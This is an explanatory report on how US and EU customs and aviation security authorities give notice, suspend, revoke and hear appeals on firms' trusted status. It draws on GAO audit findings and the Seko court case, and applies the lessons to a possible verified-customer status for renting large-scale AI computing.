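# Suspending and revoking trusted status: notice, appeal and speed in customs, aviation security and computing

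## What trusted status gives a firm and what it can lose

A government authority gives a firm trusted status after checking the firm's security. In customs, this status usually brings fewer inspections and quicker clearance. In aviation, it often allows the firm to do security work, such as screening cargo before it reaches an aircraft. Thousands of importers, truckers, freight forwarders and warehouses belong to programmes of this kind run by the United States and the European Union.

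An authority may have to withdraw trusted status when smugglers hide drugs in a member's container, an inspector finds a cargo warehouse unlocked, or a firm turns out to have lied in its application. It then has to decide how fast to act and how much of a say the firm gets first. Giving the firm weeks to answer lets it keep its privileges during that time, but withdrawing them overnight may take them from a firm that did nothing wrong. Governments have begun to worry about who rents the large clusters of chips that train advanced AI models. If they respond by checking customers in advance, much as customs authorities check importers, they could soon face the same problem in computing.

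### The bargain

Customs officers cannot open every container, so they have to guess which ones are worth opening. A trusted-trader programme helps them guess better. The firm shows the customs authority its premises, staff checks and dealings with suppliers, and agrees to follow security standards not required of other traders. In return, the authority inspects its goods less often, which leaves inspectors more time for firms the authority knows nothing about. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the office that examines US federal agencies for Congress, explains the American programme this way, and the European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO)* explains the European one similarly.

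The American programme is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs. CBP's targeting system gives each arriving shipment a risk score, and a high score makes an inspection more likely. Membership can lower the score. A new member submits documents about its security and enters tier 1 if CBP's specialists accept them. For tier 1 members, the governing statute, in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the US Code, lets CBP cut the score by at most 20 percent of the high-risk threshold. If the threshold were 100 points, for example, CBP could cut a container's score by up to 20 points, which could bring a score of 115 down to 95, below the threshold.

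Site visits come next, within a year where practicable. A firm that passes moves to tier 2, which can bring lower scores and fewer examinations. Tier 3 is for firms whose security exceeds the requirements, and it can bring faster cargo release even when the government has raised the threat level. Members may also get to use faster lanes at land borders and seaports.

When a firm loses its status, the container that scored 95 goes back to 115, and an officer is more likely to open it. A bad firm with trusted status is also worse than one without it, because a smuggler who gets a package into the trusted firm's container benefits from its lower score.

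Aviation authorities go further and let trusted firms do some of the checking. An approved warehouse screens the cargo, guards it and passes it to the airline as secure. The authority then mostly inspects the warehouse's work and checks much less of the cargo directly.

### The programmes in outline

CTPAT began in November 2001, and Congress wrote it into law in 2006. It had almost 11,000 members in August 2025. Importers were the largest group at 30 percent, followed by truckers on US–Canada routes and foreign manufacturers at 18 percent each. Membership is voluntary, but GAO reports that members accounted for over half of US cargo imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

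The EU's counterpart is the Authorised Economic Operator (AEO), fully operational since January 2008. A firm may hold either or both of its two forms, AEOC for customs simplifications, meaning lighter paperwork and procedures, and AEOS for security and safety. According to the European Commission's *The EU Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) Programme*, both forms require compliance with the rules, proper records and financial solvency, while AEOC adds professional competence and AEOS adds security standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026) establishes a new Union Customs Code and repeals the 2013 code underlying AEO status. The changes began to phase in on 21 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026).

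In US aviation the authority is the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and three statuses matter for cargo:

- A known shipper is a business whose legitimacy an airline or forwarder has confirmed under TSA's rules. In general, only cargo from known shippers may travel on passenger aircraft.
- An indirect air carrier is a freight forwarder: it collects cargo from shippers, consolidates it and books it onto airlines' flights. TSA's *Frequency of Renewal Cycle for Indirect Air Carrier Security Programs* (2022), a proposed rule, put their number at about 3,800, from sole proprietors working at home to large corporations.
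- A certified cargo screening facility is a factory, warehouse or similar site that TSA has approved to screen cargo before it reaches the airport. It has to renew its certification every three years.

The EU divides the work a little differently, between regulated agents and known consignors. A regulated agent, usually a forwarder or cargo handler, applies security controls to other firms' cargo and vouches for the result. A known consignor ships its own goods from a site secure enough that they can fly without further screening if nobody has tampered with them on the way. National aviation authorities approve both.

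### The terms for losing status

The programmes use different words for similar steps. The process usually begins with a *security lapse*, an incident or failed check suggesting that the firm no longer meets the conditions of its status. The consequences may be mild. The CTPAT statute lets CBP deny a member its benefits "in whole or in part", so a firm could lose one privilege and keep the rest.

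*Suspension* is a temporary loss of the status or its benefits while the authority checks facts or the firm fixes faults. *Reinstatement* is the return of the status afterwards. CBP suspended one air carrier in GAO's audit from CTPAT in October 2023 and reinstated it in April 2024.

*Revocation* ends the status, for example when a forwarder repeatedly fails inspections. The forwarder must qualify again if it wants to return. CTPAT calls this removal, and TSA calls it withdrawal of approval. *Annulment*, a term from EU customs law, treats the status as though the authority had never granted it, so the firm also loses its earlier years as a trusted trader, which revocation would leave intact. The typical case is a firm that hid a serious customs offence when it applied.

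*Notice* is a written statement of what the authority alleges, on what grounds, and what may follow. For example, the authority might write to a warehouse that inspectors found seal numbers missing from its log on a given date, identify the requirement this breaches, and warn that the warehouse could lose its approval. The *right to be heard* is the firm's right to answer before the authority decides, perhaps by producing the missing log. In an *emergency withdrawal*, the authority withdraws approval first and hears the firm later. For example, if inspectors find staff passing unscreened boxes as screened, and the boxes are due on a flight that evening, the authority withdraws approval at once.

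A *stay* keeps a decision from taking effect while an appeal is pending. If a forwarder's appeal against revocation takes five months, a stay lets it keep trading during that time, when it would otherwise be shut out even if it eventually won.

### Convenience and permission

How much these steps harm a firm depends on what its status was for. Some statuses are a *convenience*, and a firm that loses one can carry on its business with more inspections, more delay and perhaps fewer customers. Others are a *permission*, and a firm that loses one has to stop the activity it covered.

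CTPAT membership makes importing more convenient, but an importer can still import after CBP removes it from the program. An indirect air carrier needs TSA's approval to operate. TSA calls this approval a permission and compares the arrangement in some respects to an enforceable contract. If TSA withdraws approval, the forwarder must immediately stop operating as an indirect air carrier, even if its certification has not expired. Most of the other statuses fall between these two.

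| Status | What the firm can still do after losing it | What it loses | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTPAT member | Import, carry or broker goods | Lower risk scores, faster lanes | Convenience |
| AEOS | Trade across the EU border | Lighter security controls | Convenience |
| AEOC | Trade and file ordinary declarations | Fewer checks, and the simplified procedures that require AEOC | Mostly convenience |
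| EU known consignor | Ship goods that someone else screens | The right to send its own goods as already secure | Convenience, at a price |
| US known shipper | Ship on all-cargo aircraft | Access to passenger aircraft | Permission for one route |
| US certified cargo screening facility | Make, pack or store goods | The right to screen air cargo | Permission |
| EU regulated agent | Forward cargo that another agent or the airline secures | The right to secure cargo and vouch for it | Permission |
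| US indirect air carrier | Forward goods by road or sea | The air-forwarding business | Permission |

The last column is a simplification, because the effect also depends on the firm. If its status were suspended or revoked, a manufacturer that screens only its own products could pay another facility to screen them, but a company that only screens other people's cargo would have to stop operating.

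In customs, AEOC status mostly brings convenience, such as fewer physical and document checks and a smaller financial guarantee. But Finnish Customs' *Benefits of AEO authorisations* also lists simplifications that require AEOC, including centralised clearance and self-assessment. A company that has built its logistics around those procedures can still import without them, though probably not in the same way or at the same cost.

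A trusted status that began as a convenience can also become a requirement when later rules rely on it. Under the EU's customs reform, online platforms and sellers that sell goods from outside the EU directly to EU customers will have to be established in the EU or have an EU representative with AEO or trusted-trader status, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight* (2026). A firm whose business is representing such sellers will then need the status to do that work, not just to get through customs faster. Private contracts may have a similar effect. CTPAT members must have a written process for screening and monitoring their business partners, so if CBP suspends a trucker, its customers may review its contract too.

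The distinction between a convenience and a permission matters for procedure because mistakes do different amounts of harm. Wrongly suspending a convenience causes a firm some weeks of delay and some embarrassment, while wrongly withdrawing a permission can bankrupt it before anyone hears its side, which is a strong reason to hear it first. But waiting may also be more dangerous with a permission. If CBP has doubts about a CTPAT member, it can open more of that member's containers while it investigates. An aviation authority that doubts a screening warehouse has a harder problem, because the warehouse's screening is itself the security check. The authority must have someone screen the cargo again, stop the cargo, or accept the risk.

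### The verified compute customer

A *verified compute customer* would be a customer whose identity, ownership and intended use somebody had checked in advance, so that it could rent large-scale AI computing with less delay from a compute provider, such as a cloud company. As with trusted status in customs, the customer would disclose more at the start and face fewer questions with each order.

Such a status could be a convenience or a permission, depending on its design. In the lightest version, anyone may rent any amount of computing power, but unverified customers wait while the provider checks each large order. A customer that lost verified status would have to wait for these checks again, much as a former CTPAT member goes back to ordinary inspections. A stricter law could reserve rentals above a certain size for verified customers. An AI developer that lost its status under that law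 could still run small jobs but could not train a large model, which for some developers is the whole business.

Verification might also replace a government licence. The US Commerce Department already does this for goods with its Validated End-User programme, which lets approved foreign firms receive controlled items without separate licences. Losing the status would return the customer to case-by-case licensing, which would be an inconvenience if licences arrived in days but close to a ban if they took a year or never came. If a verified customer could also rent out computing and vouch for its own clients, its position would resemble that of an EU regulated agent, and losing the status would end its resale business.

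Two more choices would change what a customer stands to lose. The first is whether suspension would block only new orders or also halt jobs already running. A customer barred only from new orders could finish training its model, but one whose running jobs were halted could not. Trusted status may therefore look like a convenience when the customer places an order but work as a permission once training has begun. The second choice is who verifies the customer. Under a government scheme the customer would deal with a public authority, as an importer does, while under a provider's own scheme it would depend largely on its contract.

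No government appears to run a scheme of this kind as of early December 2026. The nearest official pre-approval comes from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the Validated End-User programme to data centres. That approval covers data centres that receive chips but gives no status to the customers who rent time on the chips.

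Other US measures assign the checking to cloud providers and chip recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, whose summary is based on a copy from March 2025. A draft House bill from January 2026, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), would require similar checks. A rule on chip exports to China, published that month in the Federal Register (2026), made it a condition that the recipient screen for unauthorised remote users. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse, according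 to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The newest measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It directs data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, and it requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of combined chip power, at one data centre or across several linked ones. A threshold like that could determine when a customer needs verified status. For now it determines when a licence is required, and whoever supplies or operates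 the chips must obtain it.

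## How US Customs suspends and removes CTPAT members

CTPAT membership is a convenience, and Congress wrote only one short section of law on taking it away. CBP has worked out the rest in public notices and internal guidance. This gives CBP wide discretion, both to act quickly against a member and to do nothing.

### What Congress required

Under section 967 of *Title 6—Domestic Security*, CBP may deny a member some or all of its benefits if the member's security fails to meet any of the programme's requirements. CBP can also discuss the lapse with the member and leave its status unchanged.

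Congress also told CBP to develop procedures that give members "appropriate protections" before it revokes their benefits, but did not define these protections. Section 967 does not mention notice or a chance to respond, though one would expect at least these. It is also not clear that a 90-day suspension counts as revoking benefits. CBP's procedures must not limit its ability to protect national security. If CBP learned that smugglers were moving weapons through a member's warehouse, it could cut off the member's benefits that day, regardless of its procedures.

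CBP must suspend or expel a member "for an appropriate period of time" if the member knowingly gives false or misleading information during validation, the check that includes a site visit. For example, a warehouse might show CBP's specialists a log of guard patrols that never took place. Once the appeal process is over, CBP may publish the firm's name in the Federal Register. This rule covers only validation, so a lie told later, perhaps after a drug seizure, appears to fall under CBP's ordinary discretion.

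A member can appeal to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who heads CBP's parent department. It has 90 days to appeal, or 30 if CBP acted because the member provided false information. The Secretary then has 180 days to decide. Congress did not provide for a stay during the appeal or specify what happens if the Secretary misses the deadline.

If CBP suspends an importer for 90 days on 1 March, the importer may appeal until 30 May, the day the suspension ends. If it appeals that day, the Secretary may take until 26 November to decide. An importer that wants its benefits back by summer will probably do better to fix the problem than to appeal. Appealing may be worthwhile, despite the delay, for a firm that CBP has removed from the program.

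### The 2009 procedure and the truckers' complaint

Three years after the law passed, CBP outlined its procedure in its *C-TPAT Information Update* (2009). The programme's director at headquarters made the final decision, using reports and recommendations from field managers. The director could remove a member at once in "aggravated circumstances", such as false information, flagrant disregard for the rules or inadequate security. "Inadequate security" could describe almost any serious lapse. In milder cases, the director could suspend the member until it met the requirements again.

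CBP normally suspended benefits while it investigated. A trucking company with drugs in its trailer, for example, would lose access to the fast lane and its lower risk scores before CBP worked out how the drugs got there. Members could appeal but got no advance warning. CBP told them to send appeals to its headquarters, although the law says appeals go to the Secretary, and it promised a decision "in a timely fashion" without mentioning the law's 180-day limit.

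The Canadian Trucking Alliance, a federation of provincial trucking associations, objected to this practice in November 2012, as Canadian Transportation & Logistics' *CTA to CBP* (2012) reported. Its president, David Bradley, described a Canadian carrier that learned of its suspension from its customers. CBP had not contacted the carrier, according to Today's Trucking's *C-TPAT Suspension Process Needs Fixing, says Bradley*. The alliance said the nine-day suspension severely damaged the carrier's reputation and lost it several potential customers, worth tens of thousands of dollars.

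The carrier eventually learned that the reason was a few incidents over several years involving seals, the fastenings that show whether anyone has opened a trailer. In that time it had taken almost 200,000 shipments across the border. The alliance gave the carrier's violation rate as 0.00004 percent, which cannot be right because it would mean less than one violation. If the alliance meant the fraction 0.00004, the rate was 0.004 percent, or one shipment in 25,000. That would be about eight violations, which fits "a few".

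Bradley wanted CBP to warn carriers first, give them time to correct the problem and suspend them only as a last resort. He also claimed carriers had lost certification over as few as three seal violations, according to Truck News' *CTA Renews Call for Due Process on C-TPAT Suspensions*. All of this comes from an organisation that represents truckers and did not name the carrier. But the US government changed its published procedure within months, so it evidently took the complaint seriously.

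In June 2013, after meeting the Canadian and American trucking associations, the Department of Homeland Security published a document on suspension, removal, appeals and reinstatement, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Changes in the Works for Canadian Shipments to the U.S* (2013) reported. According to Truck News' *CTA gives thumbs up to greater transparency on C-TPAT suspensions and appeals*, the main changes were that CBP would no longer suspend a member automatically after a breach, but would review the cause before deciding. If it did suspend a member, its letter would explain why and set out what the member had to do to return.

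The department also promised not to immediately suspend members for breaches they found and reported themselves. It reasoned that a member who reports a breach has shown that its security procedures work. Without the promise, a trucker might replace a broken seal and keep quiet for fear of losing its status.

Under these commitments, the Canadian carrier would have received a letter and might have avoided suspension. But the alliance did not get everything it asked for. *Are You At Risk For Losing Your Certification In C-TPAT?*, by the customs broker PCB, reports that CBP said it makes extensive efforts to contact members before suspending them. That is weaker than a fixed notice period, and the reported commitments include no scale of penalties from a warning to removal. The department also kept the right to suspend a member immediately.

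### From seizure to reinstatement

CBP does not appear to have published a newer version of the procedure. A document with almost the same title was still in use when CBP suspended a shipping line in 2019, and *CTPAT Suspensions*, a guide from CT Strategies, a consultancy that employs former CTPAT directors, describes similar steps. But CBP officials told GAO that their internal instructions for investigating incidents were out of date and that they had begun discussing an update in April 2025.

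Suppose officers at the Canadian border find marijuana in a trailer belonging to a CTPAT trucking company. They record the seizure in SEACATS, CBP's database of seized property. Every day, CTPAT staff in Washington search the previous 24 hours of entries for incidents involving members. They find the trucking company, enter the incident in a spreadsheet, tell their supervisors and pass the case to a field office. If the company had found the drugs itself and reported them, a field office would have handled the case from the start, and the case would not have appeared in the spreadsheet.

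A specialist then asks the company for documents, which should include the results of its own investigation. CTPAT members must begin this investigation as soon as they learn of an incident. CBP may already have taken away the company's access to the fast lanes before it has finished hearing from the company, which makes its trucks wait longer at the border. According to CT Strategies, the company can still appear as "Certified" during this time in the online system that shows members' status. Customers who look it up then see no change, which spares the company some of the embarrassment that the Canadian carrier suffered.

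CBP then conducts a *post-incident analysis*, a formal investigation of what went wrong and who was responsible. It may include a visit to the company's yard. Several members may have handled the same load, such as the manufacturer that packed the trailer, the trucker who drove it and the customs broker who filed the papers. CBP has to work out which of them, if any, was at fault. If someone at the factory hid the marijuana under the goods before the trucker arrived, the trucker may have done everything CTPAT required.

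CBP can then take no action, suspend some or all of the company's benefits, or remove the company from the programme. It notifies a suspended company by email and letter, and the company has 90 days to respond to the points in the letter. If the company does not respond, or CBP finds the response inadequate, CBP removes it, and the company must wait a year before applying again, according to Stagl (2023) in the trade magazine *Progressive Railroading*.

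To return to the program, the company must agree to a corrective plan with specific goals and dates. It might promise to have a second employee check every seal from next week and to install cameras in the yard within a month. It must also accept unannounced visits from CTPAT staff to check its progress. Under the 2009 procedure, a member that failed a validation must deal with every weakness before CBP reinstates it.

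The company can appeal at the same time. It can argue that CBP has the facts wrong, perhaps with a photograph of an intact seal taken after the trailer left its yard. Or it can accept the facts and show that it has fixed the problem. The second argument overlaps heavily with the corrective plan, which is another reason a suspended member may never need a formal appeal.

Members that fail to submit paperwork get more warning. A member that does not submit its security profile, the written account of its security measures, gets automatic emails and several reminders from its specialist. CT Strategies says CBP then sends a final warning, usually with 7 to 14 days to comply, before suspending the member.

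### Suspensions in practice

In 2019, CBP suspended Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC), a large container line, within days of a large cocaine seizure aboard one of its ships in Philadelphia. Authorities had already found more than 1,185 pounds of cocaine on another MSC ship that March. FreightWaves' *MSC loses preferred customs status over cocaine bust on ship (with video)* reported that MSC told customers CBP had "temporarily suspended – not revoked" its certificate, and that some of their containers from South and Central America might face extra inspections. CBP had little time to review the cause before suspending MSC, so it seems to have used the power to suspend immediately that the department had kept in 2013.

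CBP suspended two of the largest American railways, BNSF and Union Pacific, from CTPAT for up to 90 days on 22 August 2023. Union Pacific confirmed its own suspension three days later in a notice to customers, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Notification* (2023), and Stephens (2023) reported both in *Customs agency suspends BNSF and Union Pacific from anti-terrorism partnership*. Neither railway expected delays. Union Pacific told Stagl that it was appealing, while BNSF said only that it was working with CBP. None of these accounts gives a reason for the suspensions, so they don't show whether CBP was reacting to one serious incident or many small ones.

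The record is much fuller for Seko Customs Brokerage, an Illinois firm that files import paperwork for online sellers, because the firm went to court. Judge Kelly's opinion for the US Court of International Trade in *Seko Customs Brokerage, Inc. v. United States* (2024) gives the dates. CBP suspended Seko from CTPAT for 90 days on 17 May 2024. Three days later it also suspended Seko from Entry Type 86, a test programme for clearing imports worth less than $800. CBP explained that data in Seko's import filings did not match the corresponding cargo manifests.

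Seko asked CBP to reconsider on 23 May. International Trade Today (2024) reports Seko's account that it told CBP on 29 May it would sue in two days, and that CBP responded by offering conditional reinstatement. The reinstatement took effect on 31 May. Seko had 30 days to produce a plan for fixing its violations, but it complained that CBP had not told it what they were. Seko sued on 1 June.

CBP supplied the details on 11 June, 25 days after the first suspension. They covered illicit goods CBP had seized, poor or wrong descriptions of goods, defective signatures on powers of attorney, and customers who had exceeded a daily import limit. The 2013 promise about suspension letters may therefore be of little use in practice. The reason CBP gave Seko at the start was a mismatch between two sets of documents, which could have been anywhere in Seko's filings.

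Seko asked the court to order its full reinstatement until CBP proved its case. Kelly refused on 15 July because Seko had not shown *irreparable harm*, meaning serious harm that nobody could undo. Seko was already back in both programmes, and it had offered written statements but no witnesses to show when or why its customers had left. Kelly also reasoned that suspension from a privileged list will always hurt a broker, so if that were enough, any suspended firm could get such an order.

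The judge noted that any damage to Seko's reputation had already happened, so an order could not prevent it. Bradley had made a similar point for the truckers in 2013, saying that by the time CBP reinstates a company, "the customer is already lost". Still, Seko blamed much of its loss on the Type 86 suspension, so its case does not show what losing CTPAT status alone would have cost. Seko dropped the case on 3 September, according to International Trade Today's *Seko Drops Suit Challenging Temporary Suspension From Type 86 Program* (2024), so the court never decided whether CBP had told the company enough.

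### Stricter rules at examination stations

CBP has set itself much stricter rules in other programmes. A *centralized examination station* is a private warehouse where CBP officers inspect goods. The operator needs CBP's approval, and a published regulation sets out how the operator can lose it.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2009), the port director, CBP's senior official at the port, may immediately suspend an operator if it obtained its approval through fraud or a false statement of an important fact, or if the operator or someone who controls it commits a serious crime or a theft. Without an indictment or conviction, the director needs probable cause to believe the crime took place. For other failures, such as insecure premises or disobeying a customs officer's order, the director can only propose revocation. In both situations, the director must give the operator written notice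 of the specific grounds and explain how to appeal.

The appeal goes to a senior official at CBP headquarters. eCFR's *Appeal to the Assistant Commissioner; procedure; status of CES operations* keeps an immediate suspension in force during the appeal, but most proposed revocations take effect only if the operator loses. If a port director finds that a station has left goods in an unlocked shed, for example, the operator can keep working while it appeals. If its owner were indicted for theft, the operator could have to stop at once, but would still have to make sure that goods already in the warehouse reached another inspection site.

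| | CTPAT member | Examination station operator |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rules are | A short statute, CBP notices and internal guidance | A published regulation |
| Grounds for immediate suspension | CBP decides case by case | Fraud or false statements in getting approval, and certain crimes |
| Notice | A letter with reasons, under a 2013 commitment | Written notice with specific grounds and appeal rights |
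| Time to appeal | 90 days, or 30 over false information | 10 calendar days |
| Time to decide the appeal | 180 days | 30 working days, unless CBP extends it |
| Status during the appeal | No stay in the statute | Suspensions continue, but most revocations wait |

The operator has much less time to appeal than a CTPAT member but gets an answer much sooner. It also knows in advance which failures can close it almost immediately, whereas CBP promises CTPAT members only that it will look at each case individually.

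One explanation is that an examination station has more to lose, because its approval is a permission. But CBP has also proposed notice and appeal rules for several other customs privileges, including the immediate delivery of goods. It described these privileges as "akin to licenses" because firms had to meet set requirements to use them. CTPAT members also have to meet set requirements.

### What GAO found

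GAO's January 2026 audit is the best source on how often CBP acts against members. It covered fiscal years 2020 to 2024 (October 2019 to September 2024). The auditors started with CBP's seizure database, which contained about 215,000 incidents involving cargo. They then analysed CBP's records of suspensions and removals and a spreadsheet of incidents involving CTPAT members, interviewed officials, and read the detailed case records of five randomly selected members.

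The spreadsheet linked 480 members, about 4 percent of the total, to about 2,200 incidents, or about 1 percent of all the incidents. Two-thirds of the 480 had only one incident. These figures are estimates and may be too low or too high. The spreadsheet omits incidents that members reported themselves or that field offices discovered, and the seizure database omits incidents in which officers seized nothing. But staff may also have entered the same incident several times when it involved several members.

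CBP's guidance requires a post-incident analysis of each of these incidents, but CBP carried out 35, fewer than 2 percent. Officials said that staff first get more information from the member, then do a full analysis only if the programme's leaders ask for one. This practice does not follow the guidance, though it may be a sensible way to use a staff of 157 people who also have to visit and check thousands of members. In the five sampled members' records, the auditors also found eight incidents that staff had decided not to investigate and for which they had not recorded a reason.

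GAO reports that CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, or 35 percent. The true share may be lower, because the audit also gives 166 as the number of records of suspensions and removals. Among those records, the auditors found 30 instances in which CBP seemed to have entered the same action more than once. If each instance contains just one extra record, 136 actions remain, and CBP acted against at most 28 percent of the members. The auditors judged the enforcement data too unreliable for the analysis they had planned, so the data support only a rough estimate of about a third, possibly fewer.

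PCB quotes CBP as reporting much higher numbers for 2012 alone, with 1,633 suspensions and 1,194 removals, which may include members that neglected their paperwork. PCB gives these as 3 percent and 1 percent, but they would be about 15 and 11 percent of a programme of about 11,000 members. It is unclear what CBP was counting, so it would be unwise to conclude that enforcement has collapsed since then.

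Many of the 480 members may have done nothing wrong, so even a reliable rate of 35 percent would not show that CBP is too lenient. Staff sometimes record every member connected with a shipment before anyone has worked out who was at fault. Customs brokers were the largest group, at 153, and a broker may file the papers for a container it never sees. The right share to suspend might be 10 percent or 60 percent. CBP could have found out by doing the analyses its guidance requires, but it did only 35 of them.

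### The air carrier and the trucker

One of the five sampled members was an air carrier involved in a case in September 2021 in which CBP seized prescription medication. CTPAT staff recorded that they would not analyse the incident, gave no explanation and did not change the carrier's status. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023.

The carrier was involved in three more incidents while suspended. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and it was involved in another incident the same day. By the end of September, the total since reinstatement was 76. GAO found no sign that CBP took any further action against the carrier in that time.

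The carrier had about 14 recorded incidents a month after its reinstatement, up from one or two a month before its suspension, but the two figures may not be comparable. CBP officials said that around this time they had begun recording more kinds of incident, including small trademark violations and seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl. Recorded incidents involving CTPAT members roughly quadrupled between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and those involving air carriers rose from 99 to 428. Drug incidents, which CBP had been counting all along, fell from 200 to 99 across all members.

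So some of the 76 incidents may be of a kind that CBP would not have recorded in 2022. But the change in recording does not excuse the earlier delay, because the first 38 incidents came before the suspension and almost all of the increase in CBP's figures came after it. CBP had recorded dozens of incidents involving the member but had not written down a reason for not acting.

The Canadian trucker had perhaps eight seal violations in several years, and CBP suspended it without telling it. CBP seems to have been more lenient with the airline, which may have benefited from a change in policy. In the decade or so between the two cases, the government promised to stop suspending members automatically. CBP officials told GAO that they try to work with members on their weaknesses before taking action, which is close to what the truckers had asked for.

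The comparison also depends on how much each firm carried. The truckers complained that CBP ignored this, and their best evidence was that those few violations occurred among 200,000 shipments. The airline might have the same defence, because 38 incidents could be a good record for a very large carrier, but GAO does not give the airline's cargo volume.

GAO recommended that CBP adopt risk-based criteria for when to investigate, suspend or remove members, and that it document each decision. The Department of Homeland Security accepted this and the audit's five other recommendations. CBP will have to decide how the criteria should treat differences in shipping volume. Big airlines would almost always exceed a fixed limit of ten incidents a year, while small truckers rarely would. A limit per shipment would be fairer to the airlines, but it would let the largest of them bring in a lot of contraband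 before CBP had to act.

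## How EU customs authorities suspend and revoke AEO status

Twenty-seven national customs authorities run the EU's Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme, and all must follow the same EU rules, whereas a single agency runs CTPAT and mostly wrote its own procedure. A firm gets AEO status by applying in one member state, usually the one where it keeps its main customs accounts, and the others recognise it. If the authority there suspends or revokes the status, the firm loses it throughout the EU.

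The 2013 Union Customs Code sets out the main principles for suspending and revoking AEO status. It applies until September 2027, when most of its replacement takes effect. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/2446* (2015) adds the details, including most of the deadlines. Customs officials also have EU guidelines. Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, has put a rough English translation of them online as *2016 OAS Guidelines* (2016), in which "OAS" means AEO.

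### Annulment, revocation and suspension

An authority must annul a firm's status if it granted the status based on incorrect or incomplete information, the firm knew or should have known that the information was incorrect or incomplete, and the right information would have changed the decision. Article 11 of the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text that became the new Code, keeps this test.

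Suppose a forwarder's application leaves out its managing director's conviction for customs fraud. The authority would have refused the application had it known, so it must annul the status. If the forwarder had instead left two lorries out of its fleet count, the authority would probably have approved the application anyway, so it could not annul the status.

Customs authorities revoke AEO status when a firm does not meet the conditions for it, or no longer does. A firm can also ask them to revoke it. The new Code adds a separate ground, failing to fulfil an obligation that comes with the status. For example, a firm that hides a change of ownership from customs might breach its duty to report such changes while still meeting every condition.

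The Code says that authorities "shall" revoke in these cases, which sounds automatic. But Article 16 of the Delegated Regulation tells them to suspend the status instead in three situations:

- The authority thinks it may have grounds to annul or revoke but lacks some of the facts. It might be waiting for accounts that show whether the firm is solvent.
- The firm has broken a condition or an obligation, and the authority thinks it should have time to put this right.
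- The firm asks for a suspension because it temporarily cannot comply. The guidelines give the example of a company that is changing its computer system and cannot track its goods for a while.

Under the guidelines, a firm that expects revocation can't ask for a suspension just to postpone the revocation or to avoid the ban on reapplying.

The evidence can come from the customs authority's own checks, from another member state or from another kind of regulator. The guidelines mention civil aviation authorities, so a warehouse operator that fails an aviation security inspection may also have to defend its customs status. A suspended firm loses all the benefits of the suspended status, whereas CBP can choose to withdraw only some of a CTPAT member's benefits.

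### Thirty days to answer

Before suspending or revoking a firm's AEO status, the customs authority must tell the firm its grounds and give it 30 days to respond. Under the guidelines, the letter should set out what officials found and how they assessed it, and warn the firm that it could lose its status if it does not correct the situation.

The firm can also use the 30 days to fix the problem. If it repairs a broken warehouse fence in that time, for example, the authority may have no reason left to suspend its status. The Canadian trucking company that CBP suspended without warning would have had 30 days' notice under these rules.

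An authority can, however, suspend a firm immediately, without a hearing, if a threat to safety, security, health or the environment requires it. It can also skip the hearing if a warning would harm a fraud investigation, for instance because the firm might destroy its records. The new Code adds threats to the financial interests of the EU or its member states to these grounds. That could cover many cases, since most customs offences reduce public revenue, but the authority would still have to show that the nature or level of the threat required it to act without a hearing.

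The guidelines tell officials to use immediate suspension sparingly. Officials can usually do without it because they have another way to deal with suspicious goods. The European Commission's *The Authorised Economic Operators*, a reply to EU auditors, explains that customs authorities need not apply some AEO benefits to goods they have identified as risky. They can also withhold the usual advance warning of an inspection if it might jeopardise the check. An authority that distrusts a warehouse can therefore open its containers during the 30 days.

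This makes the hearing safer for the public but less valuable to the firm. If customs officers decide that most of a firm's shipments are risky, the firm may lose much of the practical benefit of its status before any suspension and without a letter explaining why.

### How long a suspension lasts

If the authority suspends a firm for lack of facts, it has at most 30 days to find them. The suspension then ends unless the authority has decided to take further action. The authority therefore has to act in time, whereas under CTPAT the member has to answer CBP's letter or face removal.

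In a suspension for repairs, the firm tells the authority what it will do and how long it needs, and the suspension lasts that long. The firm can ask for more time, and the authority can add up to 30 days to check the work. The guidelines instead give 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. A firm that needs three months to install a new access system should rely on the Delegated Regulation, which is binding.

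A suspension can also last longer than the 30-day limit on fact-finding. If the authority decides during the suspension that it intends to revoke, it can extend the suspension until the revocation takes effect. Article 17 sets no deadline for the revocation decision.

A firm suspected of a minor fault regains its status after 30 days if the authority has not reached a decision. This limit does not apply if the authority thinks the firm may have committed a serious infringement or repeated infringements of customs or tax rules. The suspension then continues until the authority establishes whether the firm, its head or its customs manager did so, which could take years if the authority waits for a criminal trial. A firm suspected of smuggling may therefore stay suspended indefinitely without proof.

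There is a reasonable case for this rule, because smuggling investigations are slow and a fixed time limit would force the authority to choose between restoring a suspected smuggler's status and revoking it on weak evidence. But the rule requires no periodic review, so if a case stalls, the authority has no deadline for reconsidering the suspension. A review every six months, for example, would let the authority keep the suspension but require it to explain why the suspension was still needed.

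### Appeals and the three-year wait

A firm can appeal against suspension, revocation or annulment in the member state that took the decision. It gets at least two stages of appeal. The first may be before the customs authority itself, and the second must be before a higher independent body, such as a court. The Code requires the procedure to be prompt but leaves time limits to national law. Appealing against a 30-day suspension will often be pointless, because the suspension may well end before the appeal is decided.

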